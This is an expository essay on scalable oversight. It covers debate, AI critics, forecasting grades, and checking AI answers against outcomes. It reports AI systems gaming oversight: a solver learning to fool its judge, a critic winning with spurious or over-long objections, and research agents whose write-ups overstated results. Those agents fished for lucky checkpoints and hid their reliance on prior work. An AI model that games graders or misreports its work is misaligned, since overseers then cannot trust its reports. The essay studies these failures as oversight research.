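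Hiding the story from the judge gives debate an advantage, since a second speaker can supply evidence that the judge cannot otherwise see. An overseer of a very capable AI may have all the evidence and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also includes tasks in which nothing was hidden, including mathematics, logic and science. The nine tasks had 128 two-option questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, served as judges.

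Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it often failed to beat a judge who simply answered the question alone.

| Type of task | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Better for three of four judges, but worse than letting the judge read the article |
| Text questions, nothing hidden | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 7B |
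| Questions with images | No clear difference (one judge) |

All of these models are now old, but the comparison with consultancy also has a weakness that newer models would not remove. The researchers had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose its own answers to the text questions with nothing hidden, always agreeing with it would have scored 84%.

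Kenton and colleagues found that when the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, debate made judges much better at rejecting its wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in the judge's accuracy on right answers cancels out a gain of about five points on wrong ones. A critic can therefore help a judge catch many more errors without making the judge more accurate overall.

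### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. In their version of debate, one model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers scored the judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

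Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. It raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on the puzzles and by 7 to 14 on the programming problems, depending on the judge's instructions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones they rejected stayed about the same. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit on programming problems, so the gain did not come just from more computing power.

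In the two pairings where the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. One of them checked the solution itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% with a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

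In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message rather than further rounds of argument, so an overseer could get most of the benefit from a single critique. The result would depend heavily on how good the critic was.

A critic's claims about a program are also unusually easy to check, because the critic can name an input that makes the program fail and the judge can work through that one case. By contrast, the council member can confirm when the treatment centers closed, but not how much of the rise in crime their closure caused.

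### People who read the debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and *mirror life* (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, then chose again after a debate or consultation. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

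| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, in a group that later talked it over | 52% | 63% |
| Debate, in a group that later discussed it with two AIs | 50% | 54% |
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |

Only the improvement in the top row was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return toward 50%. After the session, it was nine percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be due to chance with about a hundred people or fewer in each group. The other debate groups also improved, which makes a real but modest benefit more likely. Discussing the debate afterward added little or nothing.

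Readers were right more often when they were confident. People who had read a debate were right in 61% of all their judgments, and in 75% of those where their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. An overseer could act on confident judgments and look for more evidence on the rest, although only 28% of judgments were that confident.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The stronger judges already got most answers right without debate, so they had less room to improve.

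### Overseers who already know what the AI thinks

Unlike the people in those debates, the council member knows which answer the AI would give by itself, because she has already read its page. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in her position. The title refers to the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes.

In one experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that they knew was usually right. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both answers, which amounted to a very short debate.

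Participants got 55% of the questions right by themselves and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have got 75% by always accepting its direct answer. Their skepticism helped them correctly answer 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, but their overall score implies that they missed about 100 of the 576 it had got right.

Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall, people who read the arguments scored 73% and those who didn't scored 69%, but this difference could be due to chance.

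Another experiment, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, gave people much more time. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its argument for that answer, then researched online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

People with the list did no better (73% right) than people without it (74%). Ten others who researched the questions without any AI also got 73%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a group paid $15 for each correct answer.

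Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. An aide who confirms that the other city cut its police budget might similarly become more confident in the 4% estimate, although the date of the cut was never in doubt.

Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers, but another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better. Still, the council member could easily have one aide research the question before seeing the AI's estimate.

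### Critics that object to sound work

A critic can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, or find fault with a right one. Researchers can measure both problems with the FindTheFlaws datasets, which contain correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Experts marked or described the errors. For the graduate-level science questions, they tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. Recchia and colleagues asked models to judge 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to these questions.

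| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions where it found the real error | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |

o3-mini rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but in at least a third of those rejections it did not identify the error that the experts had marked. Some of these mismatches may reflect disagreement about where a solution first goes wrong. Even when the stronger model o3 could compare the correct and flawed solutions, its account of the first error matched the experts' only 79% of the time.

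Newer models do better and can outperform people. In a later version of the study, Recchia and colleagues report that the best model found the real problem in 80% of flawed medical answers, while a clinician found it in 34%. Models and people both did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model found the fault in 40% of these, and human programmers in 26%.

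False objections matter more when most answers are right. Suppose a critic has o3-mini's error rates on the science questions, and the overseer rejects every answer the critic objects to.

| Answers that are right | Objections that concern a wrong answer | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 93% |
| 90% | 19% | 99% |
| 99% | 2% | 99.9% |

When 90% of answers are right, this critic makes accepted answers very reliable, but the overseer rejects 45% of the right ones. That may be acceptable if the AI can easily produce another answer. The council member, however, has only one estimate, and four out of five objections would be to correct estimates, so she would need to check the objection itself before giving it much weight.

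Critics don't have to be this suspicious. When the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment made mistakes, they usually endorsed a wrong solution instead of inventing a fault. These critics could agree with a solution, whereas a critic rewarded only for successful objections has a reason to object to everything.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on that kind of reward. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

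In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored longer objections. Many of the solutions it defeated must have been right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing criticisms that exceeded a limit of at most 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a real error properly.

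With the limit in place, the critic made training more reliable. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

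### Flaws that nobody can find

Even an honest critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a serious problem for debates about long arguments.

In *recursive debate*, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until a person can settle it. This works well in a case where an AI proposes a large change to a program and a critic claims that one function gives the wrong result. The AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes one step, which relies on code from a shared library. The AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without reading the rest of the code.

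The method fails if the critic cannot locate the error. Suppose a dishonest debater breaks its argument into 1,000 difficult claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. If the critic must challenge one claim and picks at random, it will pick a true one 999 times out of 1,000 and lose the debate, although the argument is wrong. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments. The judge cannot solve it by distrusting every long argument, because a sound one may look the same.

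Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, which does not require the critic to find the false claim:

1. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until a person can judge what remains.

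Suppose an argument depends on 20 claims all being true, but one is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 95% chance. If the prover challenges the 95% as too low for a claim picked at random, that claim will turn out to be true 19 times in 20, as the estimator predicted, so the prover gains nothing on average. If the claims were independent, the chance that all 20 were true would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which is good reason to doubt the conclusion even though the estimator hasn't found the error.

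Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a *stable* way to break up its argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

In a simplified example, if a conclusion requires 20 independent claims to all be true, lowering the probability of each claim from 99% to 97% reduces the conclusion's probability from 82% to 54%. If any one of three independent pieces of evidence would be enough, lowering the probability of each from 80% to 78% reduces the conclusion's probability only from 99.2% to 98.9%. The protocol may reject a fragile argument like the first even when it is sound, so, like an overly suspicious critic, it loses some right answers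 to avoid accepting wrong ones.

These results are about idealized debaters and assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because its definition of stability did not work. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the error.

Debaters could also cooperate to find the point on which they disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method in which they reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. Either approach could lead the council member to a question that public records can answer, such as when the treatment centers closed. But the disagreement might instead depend on whether the other city is similar enough to hers for its experience to apply, and she may be no better at judging that than she was at judging the original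 estimate.

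## Where only outcomes can settle correctness

The council member may never learn from more argument whether the other city's experience applies to hers. She would need evidence about what budget cuts have done in cities like her own. An overseer needs the same kind of evidence about a grader. A high grade is a prediction that the answer is right, and no one can rely on such predictions until someone has compared them with results.

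### Graders need resolved cases

GPT-4o could mark forecasts for sixty reasoning patterns without knowing the outcomes, but the marks became a useful score only after Karvetski and colleagues fitted weights to thousands of forecasts with known results. The tournament's readers relied on experience instead, and the weights they gave the patterns were only weakly related to accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues correctly predicted whether most markers would be good or bad signs. But they took many of the markers from research and training that had already linked habits of reasoning to accuracy in tournaments, so their predictions drew on past outcomes. In a field without that history, an overseer may not know whether a feature is a good or bad sign. In the tournament, calling an event inevitable or impossible was associated with better forecasts, perhaps because many of the events had little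 chance of happening before the deadline. In a field full of surprises, the same language could be a sign of worse answers.

An overseer needs many resolved cases to learn whether a feature of the reasoning tracks accuracy. Among *n* cases, an irrelevant feature will typically correlate with accuracy at around 1/√*n* by chance. For a real correlation *r* to be twice that size, the overseer needs about 4/*r*² cases. The finished EQM score correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at .19, which requires about 110 cases. A single feature that correlates at .05 requires 1,600. The council member would probably find fewer than a dozen comparable budget cuts whose effects researchers have measured.

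### Grades and results for AI forecasters

AI forecasters allow a direct comparison of reasoning grades and results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Every model receives the same news summaries and market prices, then gives probabilities and a short rationale. For 100 events, an AI judge (Claude Sonnet 4) graded the models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: how well they chose sources, drew evidence from them, combined that evidence, based their probabilities on it, and treated uncertainty.

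| Model | Average reasoning grade (1 to 5) | Brier score, same 100 events | Brier score, all 1,367 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.165 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.166 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.173 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.196 | 0.219 |

Models with better grades generally made better forecasts. Yang and colleagues graded eleven models, and based on their figures, the correlation between a model's average grade and its accuracy on the full set of events is about .87. Three weak models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 4, account for much of that correlation. Among the other eight, it is about .61, which could be due to chance with so few models. As in the forecasting archive, the grades were more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for ranking strong ones.

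GPT-5's biggest advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash was in combining evidence, where its grade was almost a point higher. Yang and colleagues think such gaps are the main reason some models forecast better than others. Yet the two models were equally accurate on the 100 events for which the judge graded their reasoning. GPT-5 was more accurate on the full set, so the grades may reflect a real advantage that 100 events were too few to show.

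It is less clear that the graded reasoning produced the forecasts. Asking GPT-5 to lay out its reasoning for the judge changed its Brier score by only about 0.001, and Yang and colleagues conclude that this prompt mainly elicits a structured summary. Every model also saw the market price, which had a Brier score of 0.187 by itself, better than most of the models, so a model could do well by staying close to the price, whatever it wrote about the evidence. The grades may therefore have measured each model's general capability, which would help an overseer choose between systems but not between answers from the same system.

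Yang and colleagues also had people grade 170 of the predictions without seeing the judge's scores. On every dimension, more than 94% of the human grades were within one point of the judge's. This shows that people and the judge had similar ideas of good reasoning, but only the outcomes of the predicted events could show that the grades were related to accuracy.

### AI research that reads better than it works

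In AI research, the rationale is the write-up, and the outcome is whether the method works when someone else tests it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access.

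GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, and only 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the method's true average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

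The write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of new methods that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods. A reader could have found the explanations clear and technically sound without learning any of this. The models' working records revealed more. In one, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Reading the reasoning therefore helped expose the problem, but an overseer who received only the finished write-up would have missed it.

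Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial version of that method, but its write-up did not mention this and would have misled an overseer who used it to judge originality. The test covers only one invention, so it is weak evidence of how well AI can do research in general, but it is better evidence that a write-up can hide whether a method works.

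A candid write-up can also reach the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and computing time for experiments. An author of the corresponding original paper then reviewed each result as a conference submission. The results scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

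Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when early tests failed. But they also gave up on ideas after small, weak experiments and drew broad conclusions from the failures. For example, one agent tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed there.

The reviewers were still judging reasoning, not outcomes. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But they had worked on the same questions for months, so they knew far more than an ordinary reviewer about what a good answer would require.

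The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One reviewer read only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Both papers deserved rejection, so there was no good paper to test the reviewer on. A more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

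*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has the same difficulty, though its reviews were more favorable. AI reviewers rated five agent-written papers as borderline or better for a workshop, but nobody had compared the reviewers' standards with human decisions. One remedy is to choose research tasks that an overseer can score by experiment. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five published papers, keeps their data and scoring code, and withholds the methods the papers proposed. An overseer can then run whatever method an agent invents and measure how well it performs.

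### What outcomes get wrong

Outcomes have faults too, and the first is delay. By the time next year's crime figures show whether the estimate was right, the AI system that made it may be obsolete and no longer in use.

Outcomes also depend on luck. In June 2025, Prophet Arena's models forecast a football match between Real Madrid and the Saudi club Al Hilal. GPT-4o gave a draw a 20% chance, citing doubts about Madrid's lineup and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same reports but gave more weight to Madrid's superior quality, and put the chance of a draw at 13%. The match ended 1–1, so GPT-4o got the better score. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash had the better average reasoning grade (3.57 against 2.79), and the two models were about equally accurate over all 1,367 events, so one draw is almost no reason to prefer GPT-4o.

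A developer can also improve a score by changing the mix of questions. When Yang and colleagues reduced sports to a quarter of the questions, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128, a change as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout on the original questions. The market's score improved too, which shows that the new mix was easier. Comparing a forecaster with the market on the same questions therefore gives some protection against this problem.

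A system's rank also depends on the measure used. GPT-4o came 16th by Brier score but second by the returns its forecasts would have earned in the betting market, though those returns were very uncertain. A developer who can choose the measure after seeing the results can make a mediocre system look excellent, so the overseer should set both the questions and the measure in advance.

Knowing the outcome can also distort how people judge the reasoning. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate decisions such as a physician's choice to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. Participants rated the physician's thinking as better in a version where the operation succeeded than in one where the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both.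 When asked, participants said that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

An overseer who rereads an AI's rationale after learning that the answer was wrong will probably find it weaker than before. To test whether grades predict accuracy, the overseer therefore has to record them before learning the outcome.

### How many results an overseer needs

Luck matters less as results accumulate, but how quickly depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose again that each event has a true probability *p* of 10%, and that one forecaster always says 10% while another always gives a higher probability, *f*. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by (*f* − *p*)² on average. On any one question, the difference varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2(*f* − *p*)√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

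Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is that standard deviation divided by √*n*. A common rule of thumb treats a difference as real when it is at least two standard errors. Setting the expected difference equal to two standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / (*f* − *p*)².

| The worse forecaster says | Expected difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
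|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 36 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 144 |
| 15% | 0.0025 | 576 |

Six questions are enough to identify a forecaster who says 60% as the worse of two, but it takes 144 to identify one who says 20%. Even then, the worse forecaster would score better about 3% of the time. Prophet Arena adds 20 events a day and could supply 144 questions in about a week, whereas a council that votes on one budget a year would need 144 years. Questions that share a cause, such as ten forecasts about the same economy, provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

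Reading the rationales may not help much with such close comparisons either, since graders have usually been poor at telling good work from excellent work. But if the worse forecaster has made a visible mistake, such as overlooking a published report, a grader can see it in one rationale instead of waiting for 144 results.

Rare disasters are the hardest case. If the true risk of an accident is 1% and an AI system estimates it at 2%, the formula requires about 1,600 trials, of which about 16 would end in disaster. Nobody would run those trials if one accident could destroy a city. For such decisions, an overseer has to rely on reasoning and on the system's record with smaller risks that are similar enough to be informative.

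### Paying for reasons by their results

Outcomes can also give an AI system an incentive to explain itself honestly. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, propose a scheme that pays for a rationale only if it improves someone else's forecast. Experts report one at a time to a supervisor, each giving a probability and the reasons for it. After each report, the supervisor announces a new probability. Once the outcome is known, the expert receives a payment based on

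ln(*q*₁ / *q*₀),

where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the probabilities that the supervisor gave to the actual outcome before and after the report.

Suppose an AI system persuades the supervisor to raise their forecast of an event from 50% to 70%. If the event happens, the system's score rises by ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34. If it doesn't, the score falls by 0.51. The system therefore has a reason not to persuade the supervisor of something false. The process forecasters in the accountability experiment had no such reason, because their scores did not depend on whether their readers' forecasts improved.

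The reasons also help the supervisor avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a second AI system also arrives at 70%. If it used different evidence, the supervisor should multiply the two odds of 7 to 3, giving 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both systems relied on the same study of another city, the supervisor should stay at 70%. Both systems report 70% in either case, so the supervisor can tell which answer is right only by reading their reasons.

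An expert could still save effort by reporting only a number, so the supervisor must commit to ignoring any report that comes without reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. The proof assumes ideal reasoners, but a real supervisor might fail to notice that two rationales share a source, or might be tempted to use an unexplained forecast from a reliable system. The supervisor also can't pay the experts until the outcome is known, although Srinivasan and colleagues discuss a version for questions where the truth never becomes known.

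### A check that needs no outcomes

Some faults in reasoning show up across many questions even if nobody knows the answers. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that people should not be able to predict which way their own opinion will move. If further thought can be expected to raise a model's estimate from 70% to 72%, the estimate should already be 72%.

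To apply this to a model, an AI judge reads how confident the model sounds before and after a stretch of reasoning. The researchers then fit the line

change in belief = *M* × initial belief + constant

across many questions, and the slope *M* is the Martingale Score. A good reasoner's score should be close to zero. A positive score means that the model tends to argue itself further toward whatever it already believed. For example, if beliefs that start at 70% end at 72% on average, and those that start at 30% end at 28%, the slope is 0.04/0.40, or 0.1.

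He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting, contested opinions and predicting which papers a conference would accept. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no special instruction.

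In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. He and colleagues could not show this link for paper acceptance, possibly because committees' decisions are so inconsistent. So the best evidence that the check measures something useful comes from a subject where outcomes were available, as with the EQM score. A model can also pass the check easily without reasoning well. One that never changes its view gets a perfect score of zero, and so would one trained to state its final view at the beginning. An overseer could use a score far from zero as a reason to distrust a system, but a score near zero is weak evidence that its answers are right.

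### Checking a sample thoroughly

An overseer who can verify some answers can use them to estimate how well the grades predict correctness on the rest. Suppose a grader passes 800 of an AI's 1,000 answers and fails 200. The overseer draws 40 answers at random from each group and checks them thoroughly. If 36 of the passed answers and 10 of the failed ones are right, then a passed answer has about a 90% chance of being right and a failed one about 25%. About 77% of all the answers are right (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25%).

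Eighty checks thus let the overseer interpret a thousand grades, although the margin of error is wide. The true figure for passed answers could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. When errors would do serious harm, the overseer needs many more checks. Even 300 in a row without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

Random checks can also discourage exaggeration during training. If an exaggerated result earns one extra point of reward and the overseer checks one answer in ten, exaggerating raises the average reward unless the penalty for getting caught is more than nine points. This works only if the check would find the exaggeration. In Epoch AI's test, finding it would have required rerunning the experiments or reading the working records, not just the write-ups.

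The sample also has to resemble the answers that the overseer cannot check. A council could verify an AI's estimates of last year's spending and still learn very little about how accurately the AI predicts the effect of a budget cut on crime. For the same reason, the success of hybrid accountability in the tournament may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

### When an overseer cannot do without outcomes

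An overseer doesn't need outcome feedback when the reasoning guarantees the answer, as in a proof checked by software. Otherwise, the overseer needs it if nobody has tested the grader on similar questions. The overseer needs it again after a developer trains a model to satisfy the grader, because the grader's error rates from before the training may no longer hold.

Even a well-tested grader is not enough when correctness depends on a fact that no reader can work out from the page. To find out whether a new training method beats the old one, for example, someone has to run it. Outcomes are also needed when a decision depends on how often high-graded answers are right, because grades can rank answers without showing whether the top group is right 60% or 95% of the time.

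The council member's question meets several of these conditions, and she has no suitable outcomes, but she may be able to create some. If the council can postpone the full cut, the police could reduce patrols in a random half of the city's districts for six months and compare crime in the two halves. Crime might move from one district to another, and some effects might take longer than six months to appear. But the trial would test the AI's claim about her own city, which no study of another city can do.
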